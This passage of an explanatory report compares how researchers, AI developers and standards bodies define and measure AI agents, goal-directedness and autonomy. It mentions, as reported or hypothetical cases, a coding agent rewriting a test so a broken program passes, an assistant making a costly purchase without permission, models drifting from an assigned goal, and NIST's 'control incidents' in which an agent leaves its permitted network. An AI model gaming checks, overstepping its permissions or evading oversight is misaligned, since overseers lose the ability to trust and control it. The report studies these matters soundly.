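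Scores also grow with the size of the problem. Over four separate trials, the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.77, more than a perfect mouse scores in one trial. A coding agent that chooses among many commands over hundreds of steps has a far higher maximum score than a thermostat with two settings. This makes sense if MEG measures the amount of evidence for a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, because a longer record contains more evidence. But a legal threshold at a fixed score would partly measure the length of the task. Dividing each score by its maximum would solve that problem, but it would treat one good choice the same as a thousand.

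The tester must also supply the candidate goal. If the goal is unknown, the tester can take the highest score across a class of utility functions, or across every utility function over a chosen set of variables. The choice of variables can settle the result in advance. If they include the system's own actions, any deterministic system gets the maximum score, because one possible goal is to perform exactly those actions. McGregor and colleagues' "no-go theorem" raises much the same difficulty. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would reveal little to compute a language model's MEG with respect to the text it produces. Leaving out the variable that the system is actually steering may give a misleadingly low score, so a low MEG is weak evidence that a system has no goals. If a system takes instructions, the variables should include the instruction, since the outcome the system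 works towards changes with each request.

### Experiments in a small grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The player's task is to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on the cliff squares between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the player one square further up than its move would take it. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

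To compute a score, their algorithm starts with a guess for $\beta$ and works out the corresponding policy. It raises $\beta$ if the tested player gets more utility than that policy and lowers it if the player gets less, until the two match. When the goal is unknown, a small neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with $\beta$. This search may not find the best-fitting goal, so its result is only a lower bound.

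One experiment measured goal-directedness in players that were optimal except for a set share of random moves. The score for the true reward fell from 2.4 with 10% random moves to 0.20 with 50% and 0.001 with 80%. The highest score the search found for any goal also fell, from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.10.

The other experiment used optimal players and made the task easier by enlarging the goal:

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found for any goal |
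|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger target is easier to hit, so hitting it is weaker evidence of aiming. The score still rises slightly at four squares. The last column stays high because the player always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares describes the player's behavior better than the true reward does. In the top row, the search did worse than the true reward, which shows why its results are only lower bounds.

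Comparing the two experiments reveals a weakness in MEG that the paper doesn't discuss. An optimal player scored 37.8 for the single goal square, while the player with 10% random moves scored 2.4. A likely reason is that MEG's model assumes mistakes are rare where they do the most harm, whereas these players were as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. If so, a competent system that occasionally makes senseless errors could get a very low score for the goal it was built to pursue.

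These experiments ran on a laptop. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable for large problems, and it requires being able to run other policies in the system's environment. The score also reflects only the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

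### Measuring effort in language models

Studies of language models have mostly used simpler measures than MEG. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of evaluating agents. The measures it lists for goal-directed behaviour include the share of tasks completed, recovery from errors, and a rubric that grades how stable a system's goal is. A completion rate mixes goal-directedness with skill, since a system may fail because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it can't do the task.

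Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a goal it has been given, and calculate it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

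$R_\pi$ is the model's result on the task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of random choices, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the result the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than random. A clumsy system that uses its abilities fully scores 1, though its MEG could be low. A system that works against the goal gets a negative score. A longer task doesn't by itself raise the maximum score.

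The hard part is estimating $R_{\text{capable}}$. Everitt and colleagues do this by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks with the highest estimates. If random pairs average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model's own towers average 16 cm, the model's score is 0.5.

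In the other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and do all of this while measuring the blocks as well. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores on the tasks that included measuring were too close to 1 to be sure that they fell short.

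Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement, which lowered their goal-directedness scores. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

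It's less clear that these gaps show a lack of effort. The method assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones, so a model that also holds back on short tasks will look more goal-directed than it is. Everitt and colleagues checked whether longer prompts explained the decline and found that prompt length mostly didn't explain it for the Gemini models. Developers may also have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could then be pursuing brevity or speed at the expense of the goal in the prompt, and the score can't distinguish this from indifference.

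### Looking inside a model

An agent can also fail because its picture of the situation is wrong. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a maze and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls, with ten mazes of each kind and ten runs per maze.

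The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a quirk of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when there was a key and no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

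They then trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but it reconstructed the walls imprecisely. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed mazes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right in the reconstructed one, so many of the model's apparent failures of goal-directedness may have come from errors in its internal picture of the maze.

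This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. Some bad moves will look correct on a slightly wrong map by luck, and the real maze predicted the model's moves better, at about 87% on average, than the reconstructed one did. The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but that also means more moves can count as correct. The probes also don't show that the model used the information they found. Replacing the activity in a single layer of the network never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while replacing it in all layers at once always did. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

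### How far the results reach newer models

None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Everitt and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these models often made up the environment's replies. Arghal and colleagues ran their one small model at a low reasoning setting. They also tried the larger GPT-5.1-Thinking in partly hidden mazes, where it retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. They attributed these errors to a lack of similar problems in training, and otherwise used fully visible mazes so that limited skill wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of goal-directedness.

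*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) measures a narrower property in more recent models, namely how far they drift from an assigned goal. Models were told to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages pressed them to favour low emissions. The drift score runs from 0, when all the money is in stocks that serve the assigned goal, to 1, when it is all in stocks that serve the other. Over 30 steps, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models stayed at or very near 0, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. But when newer models took over a portfolio and message history from a drifting GPT-4o-mini, many of them continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A model's score in one context may therefore be a poor guide to its score in another, a limitation that MacDermott and colleagues also describe for MEG.

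Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like noise. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into a consistent part and a part that varied between attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, the varying part made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. In software tasks, this held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task, and the two groups of attempts had similar average scores. A consistent error could produce a high MEG score for some unintended goal, while random errors lower the score for every goal.

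A tester who takes the candidate goal for a measure like MEG from a model's stated preferences could be measuring the model's behaviour against a goal that has little influence on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and found that their choices between pairs of outcomes were consistent enough to predict new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the models could improve their work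 and the judges could tell.

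## How do AI developers define agents and degrees of agenticness?

In December 2023, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. Like MEG, the paper treats agency as a matter of degree, but it relies on verbal descriptions rather than a formula. It defines "agenticness" as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and it calls systems that rank high on this scale "agentic".

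### OpenAI's four components

Shavit and colleagues divide agenticness into four components and illustrate each by comparing two systems:

| Component | Meaning | Ranks higher | Ranks lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | How hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve | A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law | A classifier that only labels text as "law" or "programming" |
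| Environmental complexity | How complex the settings are in which the system succeeds, for example because they involve several parties, long periods or many tools | A system that plays any board game expertly | A system that plays only chess |
| Adaptability | How well the system handles novel or unexpected circumstances | A human customer-service representative | An automated service that follows rules |
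| Independent execution | How far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention | A car that drives itself under certain conditions | A car that needs a driver at all times |

Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between "agents" and systems such as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They expected AI systems to progress on every component of agenticness. They apply the concept to whole systems because tools and scaffolding can make a model more agentic. For instance, code execution helps with independent execution, and web browsing helps with adaptability. Agenticness doesn't require consciousness, a human-like manner or a body, and they rate many purely digital systems as more agentic than most robots.

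For Shavit and colleagues, an adaptable system copes with requests or events that nobody foresaw. This differs from the similar-sounding condition in Kenton and colleagues' causal test, which requires that a system would act differently if its actions had other consequences. A chat model that replies sensibly to an unprecedented complaint is adaptable in OpenAI's sense, whether or not it meets the causal condition.

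### Goals, reliability and missing units

In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues assume that an agentic system "can be modeled as having goals", including goals that someone else sets, such as following instructions. The formal tests are meant to establish whether a system can be modeled this way. McGregor and colleagues' "no-go theorem" implies that the assumption, taken literally, excludes very little.

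The assumption is often convenient because the user writes the goal in the prompt, so an assessor can compare the result with the request. But that comparison won't show whether the system was pursuing the request or something that usually coincides with it, such as passing an automatic check, which matters when the system can do one without the other.

Shavit and colleagues also call agenticness conceptually distinct from task performance and from generality of capabilities, but their components don't keep the three separate. Goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, which is a kind of generality. They also treat target levels of reliability and speed as properties of the goal. Independent execution requires a system to achieve its goals reliably. The board-game system ranks above the chess program only because it succeeds at more games.

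In one of the white paper's examples, a user who doesn't live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late to get a refund. The assistant chose and completed the purchase without supervision, but it failed at its goal, and such failures lower its agenticness. A rule that covered only highly agentic systems in this sense could miss incompetent ones with access to a bank account.

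The scale also has no units, weights or thresholds. Each example ranks two systems on one component, so the examples don't show how to compare systems with different strengths. The self-driving car does more without supervision than the program that answers questions about law and programming, but the program can achieve a wider range of goals. Suppose an assessor scored each component out of 10 and, in the order of the table, gave the car 2, 5, 3 and 8 and the program 7, 3, 5 and 2. With equal weights, the car would be more agentic, averaging 4.5 to the program's 4.25. If goal complexity counted double, the program would be more agentic, averaging 4.8 to the car's 4.0. The white paper gives no reason to prefer either weighting.

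Shavit and colleagues did not need this precision because their proposals do not depend on a system's score. They wanted developers, deployers and users to agree on basic safety practices, such as testing an agent on its intended task, requiring approval for consequential actions and keeping the ability to interrupt it. If an agent then caused harm, it would be easier to identify who had not followed them. They note that many or all of these practices would make sense under other definitions too. A law that imposed duties only on "agentic" systems would need a threshold, which Shavit and colleagues do not set.

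### An earlier account of increasing agency

The idea of agenticness as a property that systems have to different degrees comes from earlier research. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, had already declined to define agency as a yes-or-no category. They named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

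- **Underspecification** is how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact** is how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
- **Goal-directedness** is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

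Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose and read the papers, follow up their references and write the summary. A more agentic system would need only the topic. It would search the internet by itself, and the user would neither need nor be able to specify which papers were relevant.

Directness of impact is close to OpenAI's independent execution, and long-term planning overlaps with goal and environmental complexity. Goal-directedness has no counterpart among OpenAI's components, because Shavit and colleagues assume it. Chan and colleagues leave open how goal-directed a system is. Their phrase "acts as if" recalls Dennett's intentional stance. They cite Dennett, the agents-and-devices test and the causal test, but they don't adopt either test or offer another way to measure goal-directedness.

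Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy. They call factory robots autonomous but without agency, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. But the robots act without a human in between, so they have some directness of impact, which should give them at least a little agency on Chan and colleagues' own scale of degrees.

Chan and colleagues wrote to help people anticipate harms from new systems before they are widely used. They chose the word "agency" to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. Some critics object that the word hides the people responsible. Chan and colleagues reply that a principal can be responsible for an agent, as when an employer is liable for negligent hiring after an employee causes harm. They also worry that people who rule out AI agency from the start won't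 notice when they are giving up their own agency.

### What developers now call an agent

OpenAI has since adopted a shorter definition. Its 2025 product announcement, *New tools for building agents*, describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses almost the same wording, but it also separates agents from non-agents, which Shavit and colleagues declined to do. The guide excludes applications that contain a language model but don't use it to control the workflow, such as simple chatbots, models that respond once, and sentiment classifiers.

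The guide is for product and engineering teams deciding whether a task needs an agent or ordinary software will do, and a yes-or-no definition suits that decision. The goal no longer has to be complex, and one of the guide's examples of a workflow for an agent is booking a restaurant table. The guide's sample code also blurs the line between agents and other software. In it, a "manager" agent sends a phrase to separate Spanish, French and Italian agents, whose only described job is to translate a message, which looks much like a model responding once. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents*, for managers using ready-made products, instead stresses planning, deciding and acting within "guardrails set by humans".

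Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows but calls both "agentic systems", so a workflow can be agentic without being an agent. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, adds that agents work with "minimum human input". The company then used three more definitions within three months of 2026, each for a different purpose:

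- In February, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defined an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. The researchers needed a definition they could apply to usage records.
- In March, Anthropic (2026) told NIST that agents can determine what actions to take and then take them, using external tools and services to accomplish a user's goals. NIST had asked for comments on agent security, and this wording points to the source of the new risks.
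- In April, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defined an agent as "an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use". This post explains the company's safety principles to a policy audience.

The February definition doesn't require the model to choose its own steps, so it includes any workflow with suitable tools. The April definition does require this, but it defines the agent as a model rather than a system. The same post lists four components of an agent: the model, a harness (its instructions and guardrails), the tools, and the environment it runs in. An assessor who took the definition literally would examine only the model, while one who followed the list would also examine the files and networks the model can reach.

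Google's wording varies too. Google Cloud's *What is an AI agent?*, a page promoting the company's cloud services, defines agents as software that uses AI "to pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users". It attributes reasoning, planning, memory and some autonomy to them. A table separates agents from assistants, which leave decisions to the user, and from bots, which follow preset rules. But the text above the table calls assistants a kind of agent, and a later list of agent types includes programs that handle questions and "chit chat". The page may help a customer compare products, but a company couldn't use it to work out whether a rule about agents applied to its software.

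Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, define agents as AI systems designed to perceive their environment, make decisions and take autonomous actions towards goals that users set. They want developers to prevent harmful actions and leaks of private data, so they have good reason to define agents broadly. Their examples include simple automation, such as categorising incoming service requests. OpenAI's guide excludes sentiment classifiers, which also sort text into categories. The two positions are compatible if Google's categoriser also acts on other systems, but a buyer could easily find the two companies disagreeing about whether a product is an agent.

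### Measuring autonomy in use

Anthropic's February study shows how the available data can determine a definition. Anthropic can see the requests that customers' software sends to its models, but it can't reliably link them into sessions and knows little about how that software works. It therefore often can't tell whether a model or fixed code chose the next step, which is how its developer guide distinguishes agents from workflows. It can see tool calls, so it defined agents by their tools and studied the calls one by one. It also studied complete sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent.

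Anthropic's study uses "autonomy" informally to mean how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. Shavit and colleagues ask what a system can do with limited supervision, while Anthropic measured how much independence people actually gave agents. Anthropic argues that this independence depends on the user and the product as well as the model.

The researchers timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic suggests users were also gaining trust and attempting more ambitious tasks. Turn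 length is a rough measure because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for those with around 10 sessions. They seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. The agent also stopped by itself, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

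Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from customers' own software for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. Automated checks on whether a system was running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A simple, harmless task can therefore be highly autonomous, which is a good reason not to use autonomy alone to measure agenticness or danger.

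About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are uncertain. The researchers checked Claude's ratings by hand and found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. They also couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulations. The sample covers only Anthropic's models and gives more weight to systems that make many calls. The 1–10 ratings have no fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic treats them as useful for comparing actions rather than as absolute measurements, so a regulator couldn't simply adopt "autonomy above 6" as a threshold.

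Anthropic nonetheless concludes that governments shouldn't require a human to approve every action. It expects such a rule to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. In the study, experienced users moved away from approving each step. But the study didn't compare how often harm occurred with and without approvals, so it provides little evidence about whether the change is safe. Anthropic also sells these products and would bear some of the cost of such a rule.

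### How OpenAI's definition reached policy writers

OpenAI's 2023 wording appeared in policy discussions within months. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces it through two documents. *Promoting Two Dimensions of AI Agency* (Whitt, 2024), a February 2024 slide presentation for the nonprofit GLIA Foundation, quotes the definition and lists the four components. It calls the scale "agenticity" and describes it as "a measure of capability". The slides also add a second scale, "agentiality", for how far a system actually has authority to represent its user. Informed consent or a contract could be evidence of that authority.

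That December, Reisman and Whitt (2024), in *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy*, again quoted OpenAI's definition, by then without its four components. They argued that public policy should support a right to agents that answer to their users and can work with other companies' systems. They also described a progression from simple bots to "fully autonomous agents", although Shavit and colleagues had mostly set aside systems that choose their own goals. The label "capability" removes the distinction Shavit and colleagues tried to make between agenticness and performance.

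Whitt's addition identifies a gap in OpenAI's scale, which has no component for whose interests a system serves or who authorised it to act. OpenAI's newer definition includes "on your behalf", but the guide doesn't explain what would give a system the authority to act for a user. An assistant could buy a plane ticket for a user without permission to spend the user's money.

Bent warns that policymakers may rely on obsolete or incomplete definitions. The two documents are weak evidence of this because Whitt wrote one and co-wrote the other, and neither is a law. Bent's proposed alternative, a scale with minimum requirements, also uses the word "agenticness", which now has at least two definitions.

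Anthropic's March 2026 response to NIST is a more direct example of a developer's definition reaching government. A footnote to its definition of agents cites *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers. Anthropic also calls the lack of a settled definition "in some ways" healthy, because developers are still trying very different designs, and warns that overly prescriptive policies could lock some of those designs in too early. That concern is reasonable, but developers also benefit from an unsettled definition because it makes it harder to attach legal duties to their products.

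## How do standards bodies and the OECD define agents?

The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), usually known by its number, 22989, has defined "AI agent" since July 2022, before most of the products now sold under that name existed. ISO and the IEC are two organisations through which national standards bodies agree on technical standards. 22989 provides vocabulary for other standards and sets no requirements for products.

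The standard defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and "takes actions to achieve its goals". This is much broader than the developers' definitions. It doesn't mention language models, tools or planning, and it doesn't explicitly require any AI. A thermostat senses the temperature and acts on it without a person's help, so whether it is an "AI agent" depends on whether it has goals, and the standard's list of AI terms has no entry for "goal".

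Singapore's standards catalogue lists the 2022 edition of the ISO/IEC standard as current. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023) is the British publication of the same standard, which European standards bodies adopted in June 2023. *Agentic AI*, by oneM2M, a partnership that writes standards for connected devices, quotes the standard's definition of an agent before discussing agents built on foundation models, the large general models behind current products.

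### Automated or autonomous?

ISO/IEC 22989 calls an agent "automated" and uses "autonomous" for something much rarer. A system is automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. It is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or "intended domain of use" with nobody outside it stepping in, controlling it or watching over it. A system that operates under such outside constraints is "heteronomous", which means governed by others. A table in the standard puts these terms on one scale:

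| Level | What happens | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | The operator controls everything | Heteronomous |
| 1. Assistance | The system helps an operator | Heteronomous |
| 2. Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves while someone outside the system stays in control | Heteronomous |
| 3. Conditional automation | The system performs a specific function continuously, and someone stands ready to take over | Heteronomous |
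| 4. High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention | Heteronomous |
| 5. Full automation | The system can perform its whole mission without outside intervention | Heteronomous |
| 6. Autonomy | The system can change its own goals or intended domain of use | Autonomous |

A coding agent that runs without approvals belongs at level 4 or 5 rather than level 6, because the developer still chooses its task. The agent may divide that task into smaller goals, but these still serve the goal it was given. In this vocabulary, the agent is highly automated but not autonomous. The same is true of a refund workflow that pays customers without human supervision.

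Most policy papers call such systems autonomous because they use "autonomy" for what the standard calls automation. Nannini and colleagues also write "full autonomy", but they explain in a footnote that they mean the standard's fifth level.

The strict sense is useful because a system that runs unattended poses different risks from one that changes its own purpose. But it can't be used to rank current products, since almost none would meet it. It can also be hard to apply. If a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing program, the agent might rewrite the test so that the broken program passes. It may have replaced the developer's goal with its own, or it may have been trying all along to make the test pass. Whether the agent meets the standard's definition depends on which of these happened, and the log of commands could look the same in both cases.

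The standard is also a little unclear about whose goals an agent pursues. An agent acts for "its goals", while an AI system produces outputs for "human-defined objectives". The two definitions are consistent if an agent's goals are the ones people gave it. That reading also explains how a system can have goals and still be heteronomous.

### The OECD's two definitions

The OECD's February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, collects definitions of these terms from the literature and compares the features they mention. According to a trade-press account, PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto prepared the paper, and more than 190 experts attended a workshop where it was discussed.

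The paper separates two terms that companies often use interchangeably:

- **AI agents** perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy". They use tools where necessary to reach specific goals, and they adapt as inputs and contexts change.
- **Agentic AI** generally means systems "composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents". These systems divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods, in less predictable environments and with minimal supervision.

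Under the second definition, a single coding agent that works alone for a day isn't agentic AI, however capable it is. If an update handed searches and testing to separate sub-agents, the product could become agentic AI with the same task and permissions. The number of agents is partly a choice about how to organise the software, so it is a poor guide to how a system can affect people. It is more useful for finding problems between agents, such as errors that pass from one to another.

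The OECD's distinction describes one common usage, but others disagree with it. Anthropic calls even fixed workflows "agentic systems", while Shavit and colleagues use "agentic" for systems that rank high on a scale. Inria Chile's policy paper *Agentic AI* (June 2026) acknowledges that no single definition is broadly accepted. It quotes four definitions of agentic AI and concludes that all of them emphasise collaboration between several agents, but only two do, including the OECD's. The other two describe systems that pursue complex goals or carry out a list of actions, which one agent could do.

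### Matching agents to the definition of AI

The working paper compares definitions of agents with the OECD's definition of an AI system. Australian Government Architecture's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which sets terminology for Australian agencies, reproduces the current version. It counts a machine-based system as AI if the system works out from its input how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives can be "explicit or implicit". Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

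PPC Land describes how the comparison works. The paper takes the elements of the AI definition one at a time and checks whether each source's description of agents includes them:

- Objectives and outputs appear in all 18 sources. The outputs are usually actions.
- Autonomy is also prevalent.
- Influence on the environment and adaptiveness are frequent but not universal.
- Inference is frequent too, though often only implied.
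- Data and input appear in just 4 of the 18.

The comparison is good evidence that agents fit within the existing definition of AI, which matters to governments that have based laws on that definition. It is weaker evidence about what makes agents different. Every AI system has objectives and outputs, so finding both in every definition of an agent doesn't help distinguish agents from other AI. The comparison also has no separate elements for tool use and planning, which appear in many developers' definitions.

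The OECD's word "implicit" may matter more for agents than the paper's counts suggest. ISO/IEC 22989 refers only to objectives that people define. The OECD's wording can also cover an objective that a model acquired in training and nobody wrote down, such as passing automatic checks. The coding agent that rewrites a test would have an objective in the OECD's sense even if nobody intended it.

### Autonomy, agency and the proposed dimensions

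The OECD paper uses "autonomy" to mean a system's capacity to act without direct human involvement. It reserves "agency" for the capacity to form goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt strategically. PPC Land reports that the paper gives thermostats and basic autonomous vehicles as examples of systems that can operate independently but can't reason about goals.

The OECD's "autonomy" is therefore close to ISO's "automation", and its "agency" is closer to ISO's "autonomy". The OECD's definition of an AI agent requires some autonomy and specific goals, but doesn't require the system to form those goals, so a system can be an AI agent without having agency in the paper's sense.

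The paper also describes four levels of "action autonomy". At the lowest level, the system only recommends and a person decides whether to act. At the second, it proposes an action and waits for approval. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest it acts with no human involvement. These levels are easier to check than ISO's because they depend on what happens before an action takes effect. They also depend on the people involved, so a coding agent that runs without approvals is at the third level while a developer is watching and ready to interrupt, but moves to the fourth when the developer leaves.

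None of this amounts to a classification that a regulator could adopt. In its post about the paper, the OECD suggests that future typologies could distinguish systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain of operation and scale of impact. PPC Land's account of the paper lists access to tools and capacity to influence the environment instead of scale of impact. The difference matters in practice because a company can list an agent's tools before releasing it, while the scale of the agent's impact depends on how many people use it and for what.

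### NIST's changing wording

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, defines AI systems in general as engineered or machine-based systems that generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. NIST adapted this definition from ISO/IEC 22989 and an earlier OECD text. The ISO standard refers to varying levels of "automation", but NIST kept the OECD's word, "autonomy".

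In its January 2026 request for comments on security, NIST described AI agent systems more narrowly, as capable of planning and of "taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". It said they include at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". This description excludes a thermostat, which has no generative model, and a chat assistant without tools. The refund workflow contains a model and can move money, but fixed code chooses each step after the first. Whether it qualifies depends on the meaning of "discretionary", which NIST didn't define.

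The same notice treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for AI agent systems, whether they contain one agent or several. The OECD paper, published a month later, distinguishes between the two terms.

In February, NIST launched a wider programme. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols through which agents can work with other systems, and research on agent security and identity. It refers to "AI agents capable of autonomous actions" but doesn't define them further. In October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on the identity work. Such work has to address what counts as one agent, because whoever issues a credential must decide whether a sub-agent needs its own.

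By then the terminology had changed for political reasons. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that President Trump wants AI to be called "SI", short for "Super Intelligence". In recent NIST documents, "SI" replaces "AI" and doesn't imply that a system surpasses human abilities.

The October guidance NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, therefore defines "SI agents". These are systems that take in information, interact with their surroundings and act autonomously "in service of a specified goal". The text about models, scaffolding and discretionary actions is almost the same as in January, with two changes that matter:

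- The new definition mentions a goal, which the January description didn't. Planning is no longer part of it.
- Agent systems now "typically" consist of a generative model and scaffolding. The parts have become a description of the usual design, so an agent built in some other way could still qualify.

The new version is less tied to current technology but harder to check, because source code alone is not sufficient evidence that actions serve a specified goal. The agencies don't say what evidence would be enough, an omission that is workable because the practices are voluntary. They separately limit the intended audience to organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision.

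The guidance also makes ISO's distinction between automation and autonomy look harder to defend. Nannini and colleagues dismiss systems that change their own goals or domain of use as "the domain of science fiction", but NIST and its partners wrote their guidance for "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. An agent that leaves its permitted network without being told to has gone outside its intended domain of use. A strict reader could say that it has changed neither its goal nor its domain of use, because it may still be pursuing the goal it was given and the operator's intention hasn't changed. That argument is reasonable for goals, but for the domain of use it depends on a fine distinction between changing a boundary and ignoring it.

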